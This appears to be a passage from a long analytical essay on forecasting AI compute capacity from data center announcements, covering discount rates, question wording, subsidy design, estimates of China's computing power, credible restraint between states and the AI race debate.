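For a forecast of AI progress, even a large mistake may cost surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If it keeps tripling every year and a forecaster's estimate turns out to be twice the true figure, the world reaches the forecast level later by the time it takes to double:

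ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

More generally, if the true amount is a share f of the forecast and capacity grows g-fold a year, the delay is ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g) years.

| True amount as a share of the forecast | Delay at 3-fold growth | Delay at 2.25-fold growth | Delay at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 10 months | 21 months |
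| 19% | 18 months | 25 months | 49 months |

Halving an estimate for the largest single site delays the forecast date by a similar amount. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten months.

Even these delays may be too long, because the discount applies only to capacity that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Suppose a forecaster expected 48 million a year later, and only half of the new capacity arrived. The total would be 32 million, a third below the forecast, and the delay would be 4.4 months.

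A power planner can't count on growth elsewhere in the world to offset a shortfall at one site. If a utility builds lines for 1,000 megawatts and only 500 megawatts of demand appears, half the capacity goes unused. If the developer has left, the rest of the demand may never come.

The short delays also depend on growth continuing at the same rate. Failed announcements could be the first sign that growth is slowing, which would be much more serious. If capacity triples every year, it rises 27-fold in three years. If the growth rate halves, to about 1.73-fold a year, the same increase takes six years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, halving the growth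 rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result assumes that AI systems don't speed up software research so much that progress no longer depends on more hardware, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

Someone forecasting AI progress should care more about whether the share of announced projects that developers build, or the number of new projects, is falling from year to year than about whether this year's share will be 40% or 60%.

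### What published forecasts do with announcements

Epoch AI mostly keeps announcements out of its trends. Its database includes a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, so most of its data on future capacity covers only the next two or three years. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six times since mid-2024 that a site had set a new record for power, leaving out planned capacity. The record grew 2.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7.

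Epoch AI then compared that trend with five further records that planned construction would set. The two due by early 2027 were roughly on the trend, but the three due in 2028 had only about half the power it predicted. When Epoch AI included all five as an experiment, estimated future growth was 1.5-fold a year. That would be a 2.3-fold increase over two years instead of a 5.3-fold one, so the forecast depends heavily on whether planned sites are counted. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because the data points are few and their dates and sizes are uncertain.

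For the world total, Epoch AI relies more on sales and spending. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The estimate that 16 million were running assumes installation takes three months. With a six-month lag, it would be 12 million. Epoch AI used hyperscalers' spending guidance to project about threefold growth again in 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, started from the supply of chips. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how fast factories could make processors, package them and supply them with memory. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected 2-fold growth, then lowered it to 1.65-fold to allow for more difficult manufacturing, which left him almost at TSMC's own figure. To divide the chips among buyers, he used the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2025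 without adjusting them, and those plans turned out to be too low.

Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That falls between Epoch AI's later estimates of how many were running and how many had been sold, although Dean and Epoch define the unit slightly differently. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. But it measured overall progress at only about 65% of the predicted pace.

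The AI Futures Project's forecasting errors came mostly from sources other than its compute estimates, and the group says that most of its uncertainty about timelines is about what a given amount of compute can achieve. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how large that uncertainty is. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. That shift of about 18 months is more than twice the delay from halving the compute estimate.

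The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies another scenario, Europe 2031, treats announcements more generously. It assumes that developers will mostly build the European projects they have announced, which would raise the continent's capacity from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. It acknowledges that some of these projects will fail and that other projects aren't public yet, and argues that the two errors partly cancel out. They may, but there is no particular reason for them to be the same size.

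This problem affects its global total less, because that total depends on how many chips factories can make. If a campus in France fails while chips are scarce, the chips will probably go to another country. A forecaster can therefore misjudge individual sites badly and still get the global total roughly right. An estimate of chip supply is also a useful ceiling for any total added up from announcements.

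The forecasting company FutureSearch comes closest to the project-by-project method. It considered a newer AI lab's commitment to 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, for which nobody had publicly identified a site, a hosting partner or a power contract. Its median estimate for the lab's capacity in late 2028 was 0.74 gigawatts, including 0.1 to 0.2 from other suppliers. It gave a 10% chance of less than 0.18 gigawatts and a 10% chance of more than 1.83. That tenfold range seems about right given how little is known about the project.

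### Errors that bias the total

Forecasters can easily discount the same problem twice. Epoch AI's database already leaves out projects that haven't started, so someone who halves its totals because "half of all data centers fail" discounts for speculative projects a second time. A forecaster makes the same mistake by using Uptime's 50% as the chance of completion and then adding a delay, since the 50% already includes slow projects. Before using any percentage, the forecaster needs to know whether it covers cancellation, size, lateness or some mixture.

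Applying one rate to every sender can produce a total that looks right from estimates that are wrong for each project. At 19%, the hyperscaler's site in the example would count for 190 megawatts instead of 855, and the big campus for 950 instead of 75. The average rate also becomes unreliable when the mix of projects changes. If another developer announces a second 5,000-megawatt campus with no customer and no grid agreement, the announced total rises to 12,000 megawatts and the expected total to 1,405. The realization rate falls from 19% to 12%, even though no project has been canceled and expected capacity has risen.

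A forecast built from announcements also misses sites that companies haven't disclosed. Epoch AI's researchers discovered new Amazon and Microsoft sites in an Ohio business park while they were looking for one of Meta's. To estimate how much is missing, a forecaster can take a two-year-old list and check what share of today's capacity was on it. If the share is 70%, and secrecy hasn't changed, dividing the current forecast by 0.7 corrects for the gap. The example's 1,330 megawatts would become 1,900. The correction should be larger for forecasts further ahead, because companies have had less reason to disclose sites that will open later.

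The last error comes from developers' reactions to the forecast. Suppose a utility announces that it will count every request at half its size. As in Kartik's model of exaggeration, a developer that needs 500 megawatts now has a reason to ask for 1,000, because an honest request would be counted as 250. When the utility notices that requests have grown, it may discount them further and encourage still larger ones.

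A forecaster can avoid some of this by tying the discount to evidence that is expensive to inflate, such as the number of chillers on a roof, instead of a press release figure that a developer can double for free. For a site under construction, the forecaster should replace the announced megawatts in the formula with an estimate from equipment orders, permits or images where possible, and set s close to 1 because these sources already describe the likely size. The forecaster should also re-estimate the rates every year, because developers may have changed their behavior since the last count.

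### Wording a question so that a press release can't settle it

Forecasting sites ask many people to estimate the probability of an event, then score their estimates. For data centers, this works well only if the question is about the right event. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) asks about the planned size of the largest US site in Epoch AI's data, so a company could change the answer by adding buildings to its plans for a site under construction, without switching anything on.

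When the question opened in December 2025, the largest plan was for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 3,328 megawatts by 2027. By September 2026, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in May 2028. Some of the gap is probably the difference between facility power and IT power, but the date had also slipped, which a question about planned size would not capture.

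The verb in an announcement can matter as much as the number. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company had already passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Stargate's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. A question about whether OpenAI would "secure" or "have" 10 gigawatts could have resolved yes about three years before the computers were running.

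Ownership causes a similar problem. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) forecast that OpenAI would have 2.2 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2027. But OpenAI had disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. FutureSearch mostly added up Stargate sites and noted that it was unclear whether capacity at Microsoft or CoreWeave counted. The two forecasts may differ more because they count different data centers than because they expect different amounts of construction.

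Good definitions of data center milestones already exist. Epoch AI dates its 1-gigawatt milestone to when at least 1 gigawatt of total facility power is online, even if the campus is unfinished. A prediction-market question about data centers in orbit, *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?*, counts the power that computing equipment can draw, excludes the capacity of the solar panels, and requires each facility to run continuously for at least 30 days. The 30-day rule would also work on the ground, where it would prevent a ceremonial switch-on of one rack from counting.

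A forecaster needs to choose the source that will settle a question as carefully as the event being forecast. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was operating at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that the true figure was about 0.3 gigawatts, and Epoch AI moved its date for reaching 0.6 gigawatts to late May. A question about whether the site had reached 0.5 gigawatts would have resolved as yes on April 20 and no on April 23. It is safer to resolve the question several months after the deadline, using the source's revised estimate for the deadline date.

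A question about the Shackelford County campus in Texas might therefore read:

> Will at least 1,000 megawatts of total facility power, including cooling, be energized at the Shackelford County campus on December 31, 2028? Only power that is connected and switched on counts, not capacity that is planned, contracted or under construction. The question resolves on June 30, 2029, using Epoch AI's estimate for December 31, 2028, or the power supplier's records if Epoch AI no longer covers the site.

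Epoch AI's power estimates are approximate. If its estimate is 1,050 megawatts, a question about reaching 1,000 resolves as yes, although the true figure could easily be 900. Asking separately about 500, 1,000 and 1,400 megawatts makes the result depend less on any one threshold. Another question should cover whether the computers have run for 30 days, because a building can have power for months before its computers do much work.

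Forecasters also need some answers sooner than 2029. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay on AI and found two still open and another two too early to grade. With a data center, forecasters can shorten the wait by also asking about earlier stages, such as whether six buildings at Shackelford County will have roofs by June 2027, or whether the site's first 200 megawatts will be switched on by December. If the roofs are late, they can lower t without waiting for the developer to announce a delay.

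## Using announced figures in policy

A forecast estimates how much capacity will exist, but officials still have to decide how much to build, subsidize or prepare for. Two officials who trust the same forecast can reasonably choose different figures if a shortage would be worse for one and a surplus worse for the other.

### One forecast, two right answers

The three projects in the forecasting example add up to 7,000 announced megawatts but only 1,330 expected ones. Suppose two planners have to decide how much grid capacity to build for them. The first serves an industrial region, where each missing megawatt would cost $3 million in emergency power and lost business, and each unused one would cost $1 million. The second runs a rural utility whose few customers would have to pay for idle lines, so an unused megawatt costs $3 million and a missing one $1 million. With the probabilities from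 that example, each plan has these average costs:

| Planned capacity | Planner who fears a shortage | Planner who fears idle lines |
|---|---|---|
| 950 MW | $1,349 million | $589 million |
| 1,330 MW | $1,003 million | $1,003 million |
| 1,750 MW | $624 million | $1,464 million |
| 7,000 MW | $5,670 million | $17,010 million |

The first planner should build for 1,750 megawatts and the second for 950. Neither should build for the average, and both would lose heavily by taking the announcements at face value. In general, the best plan is the smallest one for which

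P(demand ≤ plan) ≥ cost of a missing megawatt ÷ (cost of a missing megawatt + cost of an unused one)

The right-hand side is 75% for the first planner and 25% for the second. Demand has a 52% chance of being 950 megawatts or less and a 95% chance of being 1,750 megawatts or less. Comparing these chances with the planners' percentages gives the two answers.

A small change in costs can change which plan is better. In this example, 1,750 megawatts becomes the better plan once a missing megawatt costs about 11% more than an unused one. A planner may therefore learn more by working out who pays for a shortage and who pays for unused capacity than by refining the forecast.

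The forecaster should leave any safety margin to the planner. If the forecaster rounds up to be safe and the planner then adds a margin, customers pay for the safety margin twice. Planners can also reduce both risks by building in stages, such as building for 950 megawatts now and reserving land for another 800.

### Subsidies that make a promise costly

A government that subsidizes a data center can decide how much the developer loses if it doesn't build. Suppose a state offers $100 million for a 1,000-megawatt campus. As in the deposit example, a serious developer has a 90% chance of building and a speculator has a 10% chance. The subsidy includes a clawback, which lets the state take its money back if the developer breaks its promise, but in this example the state recovers only 60% of the money.

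| When the state pays | Speculator's expected gain | Serious developer's expected gain | State's loss if nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| At signing, with a clawback | $46 million | $94 million | $40 million |
| On completion | $10 million | $90 million | 0 |
| On completion, after the developer posts a $20 million bond | −$8 million | $88 million | None, and it keeps the bond |

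Clawbacks can fail because the company that signed may be a subsidiary with no money left, or because officials may be reluctant to draw attention to their own mistake. Paying on completion protects the budget, but speculators still apply because a promise costs them nothing unless they have to post a bond. Wisconsin's agreement with Foxconn had this weakness.

The state can also discourage exaggeration by paying a developer $100,000 for each megawatt it switches on and requiring a bond of $20,000 for each megawatt it promises. A developer that promises 1,000 megawatts and builds 600 receives $60 million and loses $8 million of its bond. If it had promised 600, it would have received the same $60 million and lost nothing.

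If disclosure rules cover results as well as promises, developers that break their promises risk their reputations. A useful rule would make developers report megawatts switched on and permanent jobs every year, using definitions fixed in the contract. After a few years, other states could use the reports to work out how often developers keep such promises.

Most American subsidies for data centers work differently. States commonly exempt the equipment from sales tax, often with no limit on the total. A state with a 6% sales tax would give up about $1.6 billion per gigawatt on the $26 billion of servers and networks in Epoch AI's cost model, and more each time the owner replaces its chips. In 2025 Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on subsidies, counted at least ten states that were each losing more than $100 million a year. Texas raised its estimate of its own loss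 for the 2025 fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

An exemption has one advantage over a grant, since a company that buys no servers gets nothing. The main risk is paying companies that would have come anyway. Suppose each $100 million of tax relief goes to a project worth $300 million to the state. The relief pays for itself only if it changes more than a third of the companies' decisions. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, concluded in 2018 that typical incentives change between 2% and 25% of companies' location decisions. At those rates, the state in this example would lose money.

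Virginia's legislative auditors reached a very different figure for data centers, estimating in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This is plausible because servers are a large share of the cost and a data center can often serve customers from another state. In 2024 the auditors found that the exemption cost Virginia $928 million in one year and that the state recovered about 48 cents of each dollar in other revenue. But they found that data centers supplied up to 31% of some local governments' revenue.

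A state can have good reasons to compete for data centers. The 90% figure may be too high now that developers care so much about how quickly they can get power, and it doesn't measure the benefit to the country. If Virginia wins a campus that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, the United States has paid only to move it from one state to another.

### Adding up national pledges

Governments also publish investment totals, which tend to be looser than companies' figures. In June 2026 President Trump claimed that the United States had attracted $19.1 trillion in commitments, according to IANS's *Trump touts $19.1 trillion investment surge* (2026). By October the claim was usually $21 trillion. Wolfers's *How to Spot a Fake Trillion* (2026) adds up the pledges on the White House website and gets $11.3 trillion. It also reports that Bloomberg's economists found about $7 trillion of real investment,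 though Wolfers considers even that figure shaky.

The claim is very unlikely given how much the whole economy invests. American businesses and households invest roughly $5 trillion a year in buildings, equipment and homes. An extra $21 trillion over four years would about double that, and construction companies would almost certainly see the increase in demand.

The three largest Gulf pledges have different problems:

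- The United Arab Emirates pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Only about $560 billion of that would arrive in a four-year presidential term.
- Qatar's $1.2 trillion is for "economic exchange", which can include buying aircraft. Qatar's economy produces a little over $200 billion a year, so the pledge equals more than five years of its entire output.
- Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. Over four years, that would take about an eighth of its economy every year.

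Countries with large investment funds can spend more than their income suggests, so the Saudi pledge isn't impossible. But none of these pledges is binding, and Wolfers cites research from the Peterson Institute that found that several are extremely large relative to the countries' resources. A tally that includes both the Emirati pledge and Stargate could also count some of the money twice, because Abu Dhabi's MGX is one of the companies behind Stargate.

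In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which it said would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. About €150 billion of that was a pledge from companies and investors. The initial public money was to come from existing EU programs, so part of the public share wasn't new spending. The plan set aside €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", AI data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, from respondents who together planned to buy at least 3 million chips. Five gigafactories would need only about 500,000, so the submissions show strong interest in the subsidy but are a poor guide to how many chips Europe will install.

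The British government announced £150 billion of American investment during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The investment firm Blackstone accounted for £90 billion of this, to be spent over ten years and not only on AI. Technology companies had promised £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft, but about half of Microsoft's share was for running its British business. Two of the data center projects have since lost their main customer, after OpenAI paused its plans and Microsoft canceled a project with Nscale.

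Even an honest total can include projects that companies would have built anyway, as SoftBank's 2016 pledge may have done.

### Measuring a rival's computing power

Officials have to be especially careful with claims about a rival country, because they usually can't inspect its sites or question its companies. China's industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry said capacity had reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year.

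The target is less ambitious than it looks. China would reach it by the end of 2030 if its capacity grew by about 40% a year, much more slowly than it has been growing. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. If the target refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 9.9 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026.

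The unit can also mislead people who compare targets over time. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that an earlier plan aimed for 300 EFLOPS in 2025. That target was for 32-bit calculations, which an H100 performs at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so China isn't planning the 33-fold increase the two figures suggest.

Outside estimates suggest that the official total is about right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled or made at home, and got the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s. The official 2,185 EFLOPS equals 2.2 million H100s if measured at 16 bits, or 1.1 million if measured at 8 bits. ChinaTalk added another million for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for a total of 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI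 models need, was almost the same. But ChinaTalk warns that smuggling and foreign rentals make a precise answer impossible. News of one alleged smuggling scheme raised its estimate for 2025 smuggling from 240,000 to 312,000.

Individual sites are easier to check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but one has so few cooling towers that it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips. An estimate based only on the number of buildings would have included that zone.

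Cottier and Bye found signs, such as blurred fan blades, that three densely cooled buildings were running. They matched the buildings' power with Huawei's chip sales and estimated a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The top of the range is about 12%.

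The 7% compares two sites, not two countries, and other comparisons give very different results. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States.

| What is compared | China | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center power, end of 2026 (Everlyn and colleagues) | 24 GW | 56 GW in the US | 43% |
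| AI chips made in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million by Huawei | 5.9 million by NVIDIA | 25% |
| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 million | 20 million worldwide | 14% |
| One large site, in H100-equivalents (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 at Horinger | About 1.1 million at Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, in H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | 880,000 by Huawei | 23 million by NVIDIA | 4% |

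A speaker can make China look strong by citing the first row or weak by citing the last, and can even put it ahead of the United States by counting planned projects. Everlyn and colleagues list about 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with dates and another 30 that companies have only announced. Adding these to the 24 gigawatts gives about 74, which is more than the United States has today, but only because the total includes China's plans and leaves out America's.

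In August 2026, Horinger had almost exactly as much computing power as the world's largest single site had two years earlier, which was 80,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028, when a building that can reportedly hold 100,000 new chips should open. The projection includes only about 76% of those chips, because that is the share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. If the world record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will fall from 7% of it to about 3%. But two other Chinese sites may already match or slightly exceed Horinger, and larger ones may follow.

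### Huawei's plans and the people who cite them

Huawei has promised to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, the second of which is due in late 2028. It presented a faster version of its schedule in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The manufacturing process available to Huawei will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area by late 2028. Epoch AI concludes that most of the improvement has to come from larger chips or from putting more chips into one package, and both make defects more expensive.

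Memory is a tighter limit for now. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, the estimate rises to only about 11%. A roadmap that covers only performance leaves out this limit.

The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the performance of an H100, so the cluster would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, roughly as many as Horinger has now. The plan is possible, but it would take half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other customers would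 have to wait.

Many people gain if China looks strong. Huawei wants customers to commit to its chips, and Chinese officials want to show that American export controls have failed. Some American AI companies cite Chinese competition when they ask for lighter regulation. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA wanted permission to sell more chips in China, told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race.

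Others gain if China looks weak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the United States should keep its export controls because Huawei can't catch up. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of NVIDIA's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match NVIDIA's 2026 output. The direction of the argument is probably right, but its figure makes the gap look much larger than Epoch AI's estimates do. Chinese companies that use smuggled chips also have good reason to look weaker than they are.

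To correct for all this, an official can ask which policy a source supports and whether a different number would weaken its case. Assuming that every source exaggerates won't work. Estimates from people who would make the same recommendation whatever the number deserve more weight. ChinaTalk, for example, argues that cloud companies should have to identify their customers, and a higher or lower total would hardly affect that argument.

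### What a state could do to be believed

States also make promises about how they will use AI, and their rivals have to decide whether to believe them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a scenario in which the United States might gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and a rival that feared for its survival might attack first. The United States would then want to convince the rival that it wouldn't use its advantage to threaten the rival's existence, whether or not that was true.

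Their models have three steps. First, a state that is either restrained or aggressive sends a signal, which may be costly. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose peace is worth 0 to both sides and each would lose 20 in a war. If the state exploited its advantage, the rival would lose 100, and the state would gain 50 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained.

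Patell and Guest solve the game for each of the four costly-signal mechanisms. With these numbers, the results are:

| Signal | When the state bears the cost | Cost needed to change an aggressive state's behavior | Most a restrained state would accept | Can it reassure the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | 50 | Any amount | Yes |
| Sunk cost | Now, in any case | 70 | 20 | No |
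| Installment cost | Later, in any case | 70 | 20 | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it holds back | 50 | Any amount | Yes |

Sunk costs fail as a signal because the aggressive state has more to gain from being believed. It would accept a sunk cost of up to 70 to avoid a war that costs 20 and win a prize worth 50. The restrained state gains only the 20 it saves by avoiding the war, so any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive state from bluffing is too high for the restrained one. Developers' deposits, by contrast, discourage speculators more than serious developers, because speculators expect to lose more of their money.

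Tied hands and reducible costs work without revealing whether a state is aggressive. Both kinds of state promise restraint, because the aggressive one would otherwise face a war. A penalty of at least 50 then removes its incentive to exploit its advantage. With a penalty of 30, it would promise restraint, wait, and then exploit its advantage for a net gain of 20. The signal can separate the two kinds of state only in the unusual case where the aggressive state considers leaving its advantage unused worse than a war and the penalty is at least 70.

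Because governments change, a rival may have reason to attack even if it fully believes the current government. If there is a chance p that a restrained state will later become aggressive, the rival expects to lose 100p by waiting and 20 by attacking, so it should attack if p is above 20%.

Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure about the danger. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get one, and a 70% chance that the United States would exploit it. The combined risk is about 25%, enough to justify an attack. Lowering the last figure to 50% cuts the combined risk to 18%. A measure that only partly convinces the rival could therefore prevent a war.

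Patell and Guest suggest several such measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models, require earlier notice to Congress of covert operations, and appoint officials with a record of restraint. These measures mostly make it politically harder to break a promise, which might matter little to a country powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Private diplomatic assurances would not be credible, because a country could give them whether or not it meant to keep them.

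Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposal is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would have to be worth more than what the United States would gain by breaking its promise, and a country with powerful AI might be rich enough not to miss them, or strong enough to take them back. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and far outside current policy. They also warn that some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might lead a rival to believe that such weapons are coming.

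### Whether there is a race to win

Much of the urgency in American AI policy comes from the claim that the country is in a race with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. Leads also tend to be short, since other companies learn from each advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Within four months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a similar model, R1, because o1 had shown that the approach worked.

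Arbel and Tokson also argue that racing creates the danger it is meant to avert. Each country treats the other's spending as a threat and spends more, and both cut corners on safety. An exaggerated announcement can therefore do harm even if the sender only wanted to impress investors.

The usual reply is that being late would be worse than overreacting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. If falling behind would be a disaster, preparing for a rival that turns out to be weak is a minor mistake by comparison, as it seemed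 to officials who worried about the missile gap.

That reply compares the two errors but leaves out how much racing would help. Suppose falling behind would do 90 units of harm, racing does 10 through accidents and waste, and a country that doesn't race has a 20% chance of falling behind. If racing cuts that chance to 5%, it prevents 13.5 units of harm on average, more than the 10 it causes. If the rival speeds up in response and the chance falls only to 15%, racing prevents just 4.5 units and does more harm than good. Both sides could therefore agree that falling behind would be terrible and still disagree about whether to race.

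The case for protecting a country's lead is stronger for chips than for models, because a lead in chips can last for years. Ideas and models spread within months, and Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese models at the frontier despite the shortage of chips. This supports Arbel and Tokson's view that a lead in models won't last. Advanced chipmaking spreads much more slowly, as Arbel and Tokson acknowledge, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind NVIDIA until at least 2030.

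The strongest argument for racing is that AI may soon improve itself, which could turn a short lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. If they are wrong, a delay of a few months could matter enormously, but so could the risks of building such a system before anyone knows how to control it. China's target of 9,800 EFLOPS can't settle whether they are right. An official who cites it as a reason to skip a month of safety testing would need to explain how that month could change the outcome when China's largest sites are about two years behind.
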